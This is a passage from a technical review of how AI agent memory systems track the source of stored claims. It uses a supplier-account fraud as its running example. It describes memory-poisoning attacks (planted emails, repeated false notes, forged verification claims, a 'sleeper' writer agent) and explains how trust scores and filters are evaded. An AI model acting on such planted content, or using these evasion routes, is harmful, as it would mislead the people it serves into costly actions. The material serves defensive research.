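A system can be rated "full" for writing without keeping a note's source. Wang and colleagues find that these memory systems offer only limited support for tracing origins, because their designers mainly wanted good recall, personalisation and efficiency. None of the seven systems has even a partial mechanism for handling conflicts, so a new account number could replace the old one, or be stored beside it, without prompting the agent to check why they differ. The ratings record whether a feature exists, not how well it works, and no independent second rater checked them.

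The security tools do better on conflicts and evidence because they track how information influences the agent while it runs. In April, such a tool could show that the payment relied on the stored note. But it tracks only how the current session uses a note, and its record is lost when the session ends. It couldn't trace the note to the March email unless the memory system had saved that link.

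## Does an agent keep and heed the source of what it remembers?

Saving the link to the March email doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. Suppose the note reads "According to an unverified email, the supplier's account number now ends in 4471". The agent may drop the first five words the next time it condenses its notes. Or it may keep them, read them in April, and pay the fraudster anyway.

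Losing those words is an example of laundering, which is any step that makes content from an untrusted source look trusted when no trusted party has vouched for it. This happens most directly when the agent writes its own summary, which can make a stranger's claim look like something the agent knows.

A trusted tool can also return untrusted content. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline's lookup tool that returns the cancellation policy together with a third-party report of where the customer lives. If the memory system records only that the tool supplied the text, the report is trusted as much as the airline's own policy. The accounts firm would have the same problem if its invoicing software displayed text copied from suppliers' emails.

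The third route is to make one source look like several. An attacker can plant the same claim in an email, a shared document and a web page, so the agent stores three notes that seem independent. The agent can add to the false agreement itself, as when it records the April payment and so creates a second note naming the fraudster's account.

### Does the source survive consolidation?

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) compared Mem0 and a similar product, LangMem, with a simple store that keeps every message word for word. In each test, a user remarked that a colleague, Alice, had become an administrator, although in the scenario she was still a "viewer", the lowest of four access levels. Mem0 and LangMem turned the remark into a flat statement in every case, while the word-for-word store never did. When one message mentioned the promotion in passing, just after a complaint about a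 broken coffee machine, Mem0 added an approximate calendar date, which made its note look like an official record.

The remarks Kwon calls hedged were casual rather than doubtful, and none contained a word such as "probably". The test counted a note as laundered if it stated Alice's access without any sign of who had reported it. The word-for-word store labels every message with its speaker, so it could not fail this test. The comparison therefore shows that the two products drop the speaker, but it is little evidence of whether they drop doubt.

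A smaller test addressed doubt more directly. Zep, a product that stores facts as a network and updates them over time, never recorded "probably an admin" as plain fact in 12 attempts. But it recorded 11 of 12 rumours as plain fact, as well as all 12 claims that the original message attributed to somebody.

Zhan and colleagues ran a larger test with 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim, but in one the user states it, and in the other it comes from a source that shouldn't be enough to establish it, such as a tool result or the assistant's own suggestion. Seven language models wrote memories from these conversations under seven sets of instructions, five adapted from real products.

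In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model saved at least one weakly sourced claim as a plain fact. In the other, GPT-5.5 saved none of these claims. On average, the models left out 74.0% of the weakly sourced claims, saved 8.2% with their source and saved 17.8% as plain facts. So about two-thirds of the saved claims had lost their source.

The 17.8% is far below Kwon's 100%, probably because of where the claims appeared. Kwon's user made the claim to the agent, sometimes with a request to remember it. Zhan and colleagues placed their claims inside long customer-service conversations about something else, where the models mostly passed over them. When the researchers required the models to save the claim, the share saved as plain fact rose to 55.8%.

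Better instructions helped a great deal. Zhan and colleagues told the models to preserve who had said what and whether the user had agreed. This cut the 55.8% rate to 9.9%, and the models saved almost as many claims as before. The new rate varied by model, from 0.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 29.7% for GPT-5.4 mini. Kwon got a similar benefit by telling the model that writes the notes to keep the speaker's doubts. Wrong decisions based on hedged claims fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements the user had made with confidence.

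An agent can also degrade its memory by repeatedly rewriting the same notes, even when everything that went into them was correct, as *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found. GPT-5.4 could solve a set of 19 puzzles every time without any memory, but its accuracy collapsed as it kept condensing notes on their correct solutions. The underlying experiences stayed the same across the comparisons, so the rewriting caused the decline. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, similarly warns that consolidation can lose unusual cases. Consolidation could easily drop a remark that one particular email was unverified.

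### Confident wording and named sources

To test what an agent does with the source when it is kept, Kwon left out the memory products and put different sentences about Alice directly into the agent's prompt. The agent could grant or deny each access request, or escalate it if the agent couldn't reliably determine Alice's level. Each model handled 72 requests per wording. The table shows how often each model wrongly granted access.

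| Wording (each falsely makes Alice an administrator) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, no source | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Confident, "a user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Confident, forged "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
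| "A user thinks" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81% score recurs because, with this mix of requests, an agent gets that score by treating Alice as a real administrator throughout. Naming a user as the source made a real difference only for Haiku, but most expressions of doubt sharply reduced the number of requests wrongly granted.

Kwon concludes that agents respond to how confidently a memory is worded, not to its source. The evidence is strong for confidence but weaker for source. A bare assertion was enough to make every model treat Alice as an administrator, so the test couldn't show whether an impressive source would add to the effect. "A user states" also isn't obviously a bad source. In another of Kwon's tests, the words "someone said" cut wrong grants from 85% to between 35% and 45%. Kwon classes that phrase as a hedge,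 but it describes a vague source as much as it expresses doubt.

The same pattern appeared when an agent approved expenses from a remembered budget that was too high. The three confident wordings led to wrong approvals 38% of the time on every model. Hedges worked less well here. "Probably" had no effect on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen, and lowered Sonnet's rate only to 33%. Stating that nobody had ever reconciled the figure lowered the rate to 5% or less on every model.

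Kwon also tested the reverse error, in which Alice was an administrator but was confidently recorded in memory as a viewer. The three models in that test wrongly refused her access, which rules out a simple bias towards granting requests.

Hedging with "reportedly" had little effect. "Alice is reportedly an admin" produced the full 81% on four of the five models and 68% on Llama. GPT-4o-mini and Llama dropped the word "reportedly" when explaining their decisions. Sonnet's explanations usually mentioned that nobody had verified the record, but it granted access anyway. Across three kinds of hearsay, the newer GPT-5.4 wrongly granted only 5% of requests, but GPT-5.4 mini granted 41%. A note that the supplier "reportedly" has a new account could therefore help a fraudster almost as much as a flat statement.

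### Why a warning tag leaked

A developer who can't rewrite every note might tag the doubtful ones "unverified". Kwon tried this on Mem0's notes about Alice. Without the tag, all five models again treated Alice as an administrator and wrongly granted 72% of requests. The tag lowered that rate to between 28% and 52%. Sonnet had the highest rate, although it had responded most to hedges.

According to Kwon, the tag sometimes fails because the sentence beside it is still worded confidently, and the model can use the sentence and ignore the tag. Words such as "probably" change the claim itself. Another difference, at least as important, is that the tag includes no instructions for handling an unverified note.

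In the stronger version, Kwon told the agent in the prompt that the memory was unreliable and that it should escalate any decision that depended on it. Wrong grants fell to zero on all five models. But when Kwon repeated the test with correct memories, every model escalated every request. The agent had no other information about Alice's access, so the instruction amounted to "always escalate". The milder tag also caused some unnecessary escalation. Haiku escalated 74% of requests that it should have decided from a correct memory, while Qwen escalated none.

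A second record solved the problem. Kwon gave three models an authoritative staff directory and told them to check the memory against it. They made the right decision every time without escalating, whether the memory was true or false. They also followed the directory when the prompt didn't warn them about the memory. But the directory was correct by design, and a second record that had copied the false claim would not have helped. In the supplier account example, the phone call serves the same purpose as the directory.

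In Kwon's last case, Alice was an administrator when somebody mentioned it, but later lost that access. If the same session included the correction, Mem0 and LangMem both updated their notes, and Sonnet made no wrong grants in 16 requests. If the change happened where the agent couldn't see it, the old note stayed, and Sonnet wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Grading the source accurately would not have prevented this, because the source was honest and right at the time. A date on the note would at least have given the agent a reason to check.

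All of these tests are small. Kwon wrote the scenarios by hand, often with fewer than a hundred decisions per model, and set the models to give the same answer each time. The percentages don't measure how often such errors happen in real use. Three of the five main models date from 2024. The effect of confident wording is more convincing than any single figure because it appeared in two tasks and on all five models.

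### When two sources disagree

In an earlier paper, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 two web paragraphs with opposite answers to a disputed question. The models favoured whichever paragraph was more relevant to the question. Adding scientific references or a more confident tone had no effect or made a paragraph less convincing to the models.

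This result may not contradict Kwon's finding about confidence, because the tasks differ. Wan and colleagues changed the style of paragraphs averaging 365 words but kept their conclusions. Kwon changed one short sentence, and "probably" alters what it claims. Wan and colleagues also left out web addresses and publication dates, so their models had little information about the source.

Models do use the source when the prompt names it and they have to choose between conflicting claims. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open-weight models two conflicting tables about a fictional person, place or product, each attributed to an invented source. Eleven of the 13 tended to choose information from government agencies and newspapers over information from private individuals and social media users. The source may have mattered so little in Kwon's tests because there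 was no competing claim.

Repetition easily overturned the models' preference for the government's table. When a social media user's table appeared twice and the government's once, all 13 models switched to preferring the user's. Putting a different user's name on the second copy made little difference. But when a single table appeared under two users' names, the models still preferred the government's. They were responding to repeated text rather than to the number of people who agreed, so an attacker who plants several copies of a note would benefit.

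Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect of repetition but did not remove it. Schuster and colleagues then trained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer the same way with and without repetition. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect by up to 79.2%, and the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preference between sources.

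They also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's answer contradicted the preference it had shown when choosing between tables. A model's stated opinion of a source therefore does not reliably predict how much weight it will give that source.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, measured this gap more precisely. In their scenarios, two sources give conflicting reports. One has been right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which report it supported. They then swapped the two records to see whether the model would change its choice.

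| Model | Identified the better source | Change in choice when the records were swapped (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

Every model in the table could identify the better source, but some then ignored source quality. Irrelevant features sometimes had more effect on their choices. Changing the order of the text moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points, whereas swapping the records moved them by less than one point.

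Repeating a report moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 2.0 points in this study, whereas repetition had a larger effect in Schuster's. The scenarios here traced each report back to the observation behind it, which made it clear that a repeated report contained nothing new, while Schuster's study gave models only duplicate tables.

Restating the facts about each source in the prompt raised the effect of the swap on Qwen3.5-27B from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Arranging the same facts as a ledger added nothing, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64.4 points. Qwen3.6-27B improved in much the same way, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B never got above 0.6. A tidy provenance record may therefore change little unless the prompt also explains how to use it.

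### Labels that come with a rule

Zhan and colleagues tested labels of this kind. Each label states a memory's authority, meaning what it is allowed to justify. "Authorized" memories have the user's direct support. "Attested" ones come from the assistant and can't establish what the user wants. "Unendorsed" ones can't supply a detail for a protected action, such as changing a customer's profile, until the user confirms it. The researchers gave seven models a memory and a task that needed it, then counted how often each model acted when it shouldn't have and how often it acted when it should have.

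| What the agent saw | Acted without authority | Acted correctly with authority |
|---|---|---|
| The claim as a plain fact | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The plain claim and a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The plain claim, its correct label and the rule | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source, its correct label and the rule | 2.7% | 53.9% |

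The general warning suppressed good and bad actions equally, much like Kwon's instruction to distrust. The labels stopped most of the bad actions and none of the good ones. They worked better than Kwon's "unverified" tag because the prompt defined what each label permitted and different memories carried different labels. The models were also newer, although GPT-5.4 mini still acted without authority in 33.1% of cases when it saw a plain claim with a label.

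Stating the source in words helped a little here and hardly at all in Kwon's test. The wording probably explains the difference, since "a third-party report says" warns the reader in a way that "a user states" does not. Zhan and colleagues had also told their agents that a memory could fill in a missing detail only as far as the way it was presented allowed.

The labels in the table were correct by design. In a fuller test, a model assigned the labels by reading the original conversation, and unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none. This labelling was possible only because the conversation was still available.

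### Training models to rank their inputs

Developers have also tried to train models to heed the source of an instruction. An instruction hierarchy ranks the parts of a model's input, usually with the system prompt first, then the developer, the user and tool outputs. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits with the higher ones. *Control Illusion* (2025) found that models did not do this reliably, even in simple conflicts over the length or language of an answer.

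Training has made models better at following higher-ranked instructions when lower-ranked ones conflict with them. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini against another model that kept generating lower-ranked messages to mislead it, while a short program checked which instruction GPT-5-Mini had obeyed. Its average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its resistance to human attackers rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) makes training examples with fewer resources, by running programs that carry out each of two conflicting instructions.

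This training should help against a planted instruction to forward invoices. It is much less clear that it would help with the supplier's account number, which is a claim rather than an instruction and doesn't conflict with anything the bookkeeper has said. Memory can also undo the ranking: in an agent such as HERMES, whose notes go into the system prompt, an instruction from a stranger's email could be given the highest rank.

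More detailed rankings are harder for models to follow. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) numbered each instruction and told the model to follow the one with the lower number when instructions conflicted. With up to 12 levels, even the best models completed fewer than half the tasks correctly. Changing only the format of the numbers lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than eight percentage points. The scoring was strict, since one wrong choice among several conflicts failed the whole task. This strictness helps explain why three labels on a single memory worked much better for Zhan, Guo and colleagues.

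Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify who is speaking more by the style of the text than by its role label. If the same is true of memories, an agent that rewrites an email as a note in its own style becomes more likely to trust the email's claim, whatever label the note carries.

### What this means for showing the model a grade

If the accounts agent's developer wants to print a grade beside every note, the memory system has to assign the grade when the email arrives, store it in a separate field, and copy it whenever the agent rewrites the note. If the grade is part of the note's text, it may be lost in the next summary. An attacker could also write a good grade into the email. Kwon's agents believed forged claims of verification by the IT department or a security audit as readily as a bare assertion.

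The agent also needs a rule that says what to do with each grade. A model can't interpret "F5" unless the prompt explains it, and the Admiralty Code has 36 combinations to explain. A rule such as "do not pay an account if only an unconfirmed email supports it" would be easier to follow. The developer would still have to test the rule on the agent's model and retest it whenever the model changes, because the same information about a source completely determined GPT-6 Sol's choices but had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B's.

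Even with correct labels and a clear rule, agents in the best condition of Zhan, Guo and colleagues' test acted without authority in 2.7% of cases. That rate may be acceptable for restaurant recommendations, but a fraudster can send a hundred emails and needs only one of them to trigger a payment. For consequential actions, ordinary software outside the model would have to read the grade and enforce the rule. Software can also use the grade earlier, to select which notes the model receives.

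## Can a trust score steer what an agent retrieves?

Most memory systems retrieve notes solely by their similarity to the request, which favours a planted note that repeats the request's words. Trust-weighted retrieval also scores each note by how much its source is trusted, and ranks notes by both measures. If this works, the planted note never reaches the model, so the defence doesn't depend on the model following a warning attached to the note.

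Designs usually combine trust and similarity scores in a weighted sum. For instance, *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) ranks documents by α × trust + (1 − α) × similarity, where α is the weight given to trust. Other designs multiply the two scores, or use trust to decide which notes to store.

### Where the trust number comes from

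The simplest way to assign trust scores is a fixed table with one value per channel or type of source. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a paper on health information, gives peer-reviewed work 0.95, government pages 0.90, blogs 0.50, user posts 0.40, unknown sources 0.35 and AI-generated text 0.30. These values are assumed, not measured. An attacker can't raise them by rewording a message, but a table like this gives every blog the same score.

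abmind's *Classification System* documents an open-source memory program modelled on the Admiralty Code. It scores source reliability from 0 to 3 and the accuracy of the information from 0 to 4, and adds a combined credibility score. When ranking notes, it multiplies each note's score by 0.5 + 0.5 × (reliability ÷ 3). A source of unknown reliability has a 0 and gets a factor of 0.5, while an unreliable source has a 1 and gets 0.67. All else equal, a note from a source known to be bad therefore outranks one that nobody has assessed, which repeats the old mistake of reading F as the worst grade. The two scales aren't independent either, because a source counts as reliable once the user or several other sources confirm its claim.

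Trust can also follow a track record. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) lets agents and people vote on each memory. If v votes have come in and a share R of them are positive, the rating is

(v × R + m × 0.5) ÷ (v + m),

where m works like a number of neutral votes cast in advance. With m = 10, three positive votes out of three give 0.62 instead of 1, so a few friendly votes can't make a memory look excellent. The full score runs from 0 to 10 and also rewards a working example, a list of caveats and recent writing. A new memory with all three starts at 7.0 before anyone has voted, and an attacker could supply all three.

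*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) instead adjusts a source's reliability based on users' feedback on the answers it contributed to. In the supplier case, that feedback would arrive after the firm had lost its money.

### A writer's track record

*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a store on the user's own computer that several AI agents can share. Each note has four provenance fields: the agent that wrote it, the protocol it arrived through, the agent's trust score at the time, and a dated list of later changes and the agent that made each one.

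Every agent starts with a score of 1.0. After each signal about its behaviour,

new score = old score + δ ÷ (1 + 0.01n),

where n is the number of signals so far and δ is the size of the new one. A consistent write adds 0.01 and a recall that proves correct adds 0.015, while a contradictory write subtracts 0.02 and flagged content subtracts 0.03. The longer an agent's history, the less each signal moves its score. Below 0.3, the system stops the agent from writing or deleting.

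Bhardwaj tested a different rule, in which an agent's score was its share of good signals. Agents started at 0.667, as if the system had already seen two good signals and one bad one. A "sleeper" agent behaved well for 100 operations and then wrote contradictory material for 100 more. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, low enough for the system to block it. If every signal had counted equally, the score would have ended at (2 + 100) ÷ (3 + 200), or about 0.50, so the test must have weighted bad signals more heavily.

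Under the published rule, a sleeper with 100 recorded signals and a score of 1.0 could make more than 80 contradictory writes before its score fell to 0.3 and the block took effect. The supplier fraud needs only one write. The score also belongs to the agent that wrote the note, not to the origin of its content, so if an accounts agent with a spotless record saved a note from the fraudster's email, the note would get that agent's high score.

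In this version, the trust score could block an agent but didn't affect how the system ranked notes. Bhardwaj's *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) describes a later version in which low-trust notes fade about three times as fast. If an ordinary note kept half its strength after a month, a low-trust one would keep an eighth. That would weaken the March note by the time of the April payment, but a genuine notice that nobody had confirmed would fade just as quickly.

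### Adding age and agreement

The Multimodal Memory Agent, which handles both text and images, combines several of these signals. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MMA*, calculate

confidence = w₁ × source + w₂ × age + w₃ × agreement.

The source value comes from a fixed table, and the age value halves over a set period. To calculate agreement, the system multiplies the confidence of each of the other retrieved notes by its cosine similarity to the note in question, then averages the results. The agent gives more weight to notes with high confidence and can decline to answer when support is weak.

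Cosine similarity is a poor test of agreement because it mostly measures whether two notes are about the same thing. Two notes that give different account numbers for one supplier would have almost the same embedding, so each would probably raise the other's confidence score.

The results are mixed. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, accuracy was 59.9% with or without the confidence score, but it varied less over three runs with the score. Dropping the source value raised accuracy slightly, to 60.5%, which makes sense because all the evidence came from Wikipedia. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, the full system lowered accuracy from 77.4% to 72.3% and increased wrong answers from 317 to 335. Without the agreement term, wrong answers fell to 298 and accuracy was 75.9%.

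Lu and colleagues also built a test in which a picture supports a speaker who has usually been wrong against one who has usually been right. Their agent correctly sided with the picture in 41.2% of these cases. The system they built on never did, but it had retrieved so little that it answered "unknown" every time. When nobody could know the answer, "unknown" was correct, and their agent often gave a definite answer after seeing an irrelevant picture. None of these experiments included an attacker.

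### Limiting what a weak source can shift

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) presents Nous, a memory that stores beliefs instead of notes. For each attribute, such as a supplier's account number, Nous keeps a probability for every value it has encountered. When a report arrives, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It models the source as reporting the true value with probability r and divides the remaining 1 − r among the other values.

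This adds little unless r differs between sources. In a simulation with conflicting reports, Nous predicted the current value 67.1% of the time when every report had the same r, compared with 73.5% for keeping the latest value. When r matched each source's real reliability, Nous scored 100%.

Singh first had a language model estimate r from the wording, so that "I think" lowered it and "confirmed" raised it. A false claim in confident language then got 0.96. Nous therefore uses

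r = the lower of the channel's trust and the wording's confidence.

Doubtful wording can still lower r, but confident wording can't lift it above the channel's limit.

In the main test, four trusted reports established a value, and then up to 50 false ones arrived through a channel with a trust score of 0.2. The false reports never changed the belief. But a memory that kept the latest value switched to the false one every time, and a memory that used the majority value switched once the false reports outnumbered the true ones.

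Sending more emails doesn't help the attacker when trust is low. Suppose only two account numbers are possible. With r = 0.2, Nous assigns a report of the new number a probability of 0.2 if that number is right and 0.8 if it's wrong. Each fraudulent email therefore raises the probability of the old number, and fifty bring it close to 1. At r = 0.5 the emails have no effect, and above that each one raises the probability of the new number. This fits Singh's finding that the protection holds up to a trust of 0.5 and fails above about 0.55.

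But Nous treats a claim from an unverified source as evidence that the claim is false, even when the claim is a true correction. The bottom rows of Icard's table show the same fault. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a trust of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%.

The limit of 0.5 also applies only when there are two possible values. Under the published formula, the limit with n values is 1/n. With six possible account numbers, a report with r = 0.2 gives a weight of 0.2 to its own claim and 0.8 ÷ 5 = 0.16 to each alternative. It therefore slightly favours its own claim, and enough repetition would change the belief. An attacker might exploit this by planting a few extra numbers first.

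Singh also gave every channel its correct trust value in advance. When the false report came through a trusted tool and kept the tool's high value, the attack succeeded every time. Preventing this requires tracing content through the tool to its origin, which Nous doesn't do.

### What plain false statements cost

In *Utility Under Attack* (August 2026), Arulnidhi Karunanidhi tested trust-weighted ranking on Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi builds. The questions came from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the evidence for each answer is hidden among about 50 chat sessions. Aegis retrieved 15 notes per question, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered from them with an accuracy of 0.850 on a sample of 120 questions.

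A smaller model then wrote three short exchanges for each question that stated a wrong answer in the question's own words. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, and the planted exchange gave the number as 15. The model wrote the exchanges in a single pass, without tuning them to the retrieval method. The 360 false exchanges made up about 1.2% of the memory and cut accuracy to 0.300.

Aegis screens each note before storing it. It checks the format, looks for leaked secrets and known injection phrases, and can then have a language model check the note. This screening refused none of the 360 false notes, which contained no instructions, though in a separate test it caught 83.2% of instructions hidden in tool outputs. It also refused 109 of 124,462 genuine exchanges because it mistook text in them for leaked passwords. The abstract pairs the 83.2% with a false-alarm rate of 1.5% on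 harmless text full of suspicious words, but that rate belongs to the version without the language model. The full version, which includes the model, flagged 3.5% of the harmless text.

Karunanidhi reports the damage as utility retained, which is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on the clean memory. Here it is 0.300 ÷ 0.850, or 35%. An attack success rate would miss some of this loss, because an agent that retrieves nothing never repeats the attacker's claim, so it looks perfectly safe. However, utility retained counts a wrong answer and a refusal as equally bad. For the accounts agent, a wrong answer is worse because it loses the money, while a refusal only sends the agent back to the bookkeeper.

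### How much similarity can trust outweigh?

Aegis ranks a note by

w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + smaller terms for age, past usefulness and provenance metadata.

Untrusted channels, such as web pages and tool outputs, get a trust score of 0. Unknown channels get 0.5, and internal channels, such as the user's own messages, get 0.7. Privileged channels get 0.85 and system channels get 1.0.

Suppose an untrusted false note competes with an internal true one and the smaller terms are equal. The false note ranks higher if

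w_s × (its similarity) > w_s × (the true note's similarity) + w_t × 0.7.

For the false note to rank higher, its advantage in similarity has to exceed w_t × 0.7 ÷ w_s. With Aegis's default weights, w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, this margin is 0.175. The false notes were written to resemble the questions and had an advantage of 0.32, so the default setting was almost useless. Its accuracy was 0.317, statistically indistinguishable from no defence.

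Karunanidhi then changed the weights to w_t = 0.35 and w_s = 0.45, which raised the margin to 0.544. A false note ranked first for 2% of questions, compared with 100% without a defence. Accuracy rose to 0.475, or 56% of the clean accuracy.

An example with invented similarities shows what else the higher weight does. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the April invoice, and the memory holds four notes:

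| Note | Trust | Similarity | Score, shipped weights | Score, raised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old account number, from the bookkeeper | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.405 | 0.470 |
| New account number, from the fraudster's email | 0 | 0.82 | 0.492 | 0.369 |
| Amount due, from the supplier's real email | 0 | 0.70 | 0.420 | 0.315 |
| How to name invoice files, from the bookkeeper | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.285 | 0.380 |

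With the shipped weights, for instance, the first note scores 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.405, and the fraudster's note ranks first. With the raised weights, the bookkeeper's account number ranks first, but the advice on file names also moves above both emails. An agent that retrieves two notes would get the right account and the advice on file names, but not the amount to pay.

### When the truth arrives by an untrusted channel

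In that experiment, only the false notes had the untrusted label, so the label revealed which notes were false. Karunanidhi therefore built two more versions of the memory.

In the first, a random fifth of the genuine exchanges that held no evidence also became untrusted, so about 94% of the untrusted material was now harmless. The raised weights still lifted accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. This figure overstates how well the defence works, because none of the harmless untrusted notes contained an answer, so excluding them removed distractions without losing any answers. However, fewer distractions may not explain why the result beat the earlier 0.475, since the clean memory contained all of them and still scored 0.850.

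The second version had no false notes, and the exchanges that contained the answers were labeled untrusted. Accuracy fell from 0.858 without trust weighting to 0.0417 (5 of 120 questions) with the raised weights. With those weights, none of the exchanges containing the evidence reached the model, and it declined to answer in 96.2% of its responses.

Karunanidhi calls this a constructed worst case and estimates that the loss grows in proportion to the share of evidence on untrusted channels, so a firm with 10% of its evidence there would lose about 10% of its answerable questions. An accounts agent might be close to the worst case, because most of what it needs to know about an invoice comes from the supplier's emails.

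### The cost on an ordinary day

Researchers can miss losses like these if they test a defence only under attack. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four memory defences on ordinary LoCoMo conversations. One of them blocks anything that didn't come from the user. It blocked nothing in this test, because the conversations have no field for origin and the software treated everything as written by the user. Its measured loss of zero therefore doesn't predict the loss for a firm whose information arrives by email.

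Another defence used a language model to judge each retrieved memory without showing it the question or the original conversation. The defence withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions, and a blind review found a reason in the text for only 2 of 50 sampled removals. Accuracy did not detectably change. Measures based on accuracy, including utility retained, can therefore miss unjustified removals when the agent does not need the removed memories.

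### Is there really no usable weight?

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight for an additive trust term is usable, at least with similarity scores like those in the tests. Any weight large enough to stop an attacker who can shape the text would also exclude all untrusted content.

The experiments don't quite establish this. They cover two settings, and nobody has tried any in between, such as a margin of 0.35, which would just exceed the false notes' average advantage. "Altogether" is also too strong, since false notes still took up 8.8% of the retrieved context at the raised weights. They no longer ranked first, but they still outscored less relevant trusted notes lower in the ranking. All the measurements come from one memory system, one embedding model and one model answering the questions. Karunanidhi's stake in Aegis is less of a concern because the main results are unfavorable to Aegis.

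The fraudster's email and the supplier's real email arrive by the same channel, so the trust term is the same for both. The fraudster's email ranks higher because it matches the request more closely, and no value of the trust weight w_t can reverse that. As w_t rises, the agent first retrieves both emails, then only the false one, then neither.

Multiplying similarity by trust, instead of adding the two, fixes part of the problem. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* first selects three times as many documents as it needs by similarity, then multiplies each one's similarity by the trust value of its source. If the bookkeeper's messages have a value of 1 and emails 0.5, the four notes in the example score 0.50, 0.41, 0.35 and 0.30. The filing advice now comes last, because a high trust value can't raise an irrelevant note's score much. But the false email still scores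 higher than the real one, and with Aegis's value of 0 for untrusted channels, every email would score zero. Aegis also selects candidates by similarity first, so that step isn't enough on its own.

A stricter option is to apply trust before anything enters the store. In *Forget to Improve*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026) score each memory as its estimated value minus its estimated harm, divided by its size. The harm includes a risk based on the memory's origin, how often it has been reinforced and whether it resembles an injected instruction. On small models meant for phones and robots, the system reduced the success rate of injected memories from 75% to zero. Scoring by value alone didn't work because the attacker had written those memories to look useful. However, a plain account number doesn't resemble an instruction, so it would probably get a lower risk score than the attacks in this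 test.

Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many of the retrieved notes can be untrusted, while reserving some places for them, but hasn't built or tested this. The reserved places would have kept at least some of the evidence in the version where the raised weights excluded all of it. The limit would also keep an attacker from filling the context with false notes, however similar they were to the request.

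A cap might achieve little against the attack in this study, though. A cap of three untrusted notes among the 15 retrieved could still admit all three false notes for each question, as happened with no defence. The false notes lowered accuracy even when the genuine evidence was also retrieved. In the version with harmless untrusted notes, the undefended system retrieved that evidence for 99.2% of questions, but its accuracy was only 0.317. At the raised weights in the first experiment, an average of about 1.3 false notes among the 15 was enough to hold accuracy at 0.475. Even a cap of one could therefore leave the model with a true note, a false note and no reason to prefer the true one.

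A cap would probably work better if the model could also see which notes were untrusted and had a rule for what they may justify, like the labels that Zhan, Guo and colleagues tested. The agent could then use the supplier's email to find the amount due but refuse to change the account number based on an email alone. Even a genuine change would need support from a source outside email, because the fraudster uses email too.

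## When should agreement between sources raise a memory's grade?

A second source is useful because it may be right when the first is wrong, which a copy of the first can't be. Suppose the accounts agent has three notes that give the same new account number for the supplier. Everything else it knows gives that number a 20% chance of being genuine, or odds of 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, an independent report that is four times as likely if the number is genuine as if it isn't multiplies those odds by 4. The result therefore depends heavily on where the notes came from:

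| Three agreeing notes | The odds are multiplied by | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent reports | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| The second and third each have a 50% chance of being copies of the first | 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| Three copies of one report | 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

For the middle row, suppose the second note has an even chance of being a copy of the first. Suppose also that an independent source would give this number 80% of the time if it were genuine and 20% of the time if it weren't. A copy always agrees with the first report. The chance that the second note agrees is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the number is genuine and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it isn't, a ratio of 1.5. An even chance of copying removes much more than half of the second note's value.

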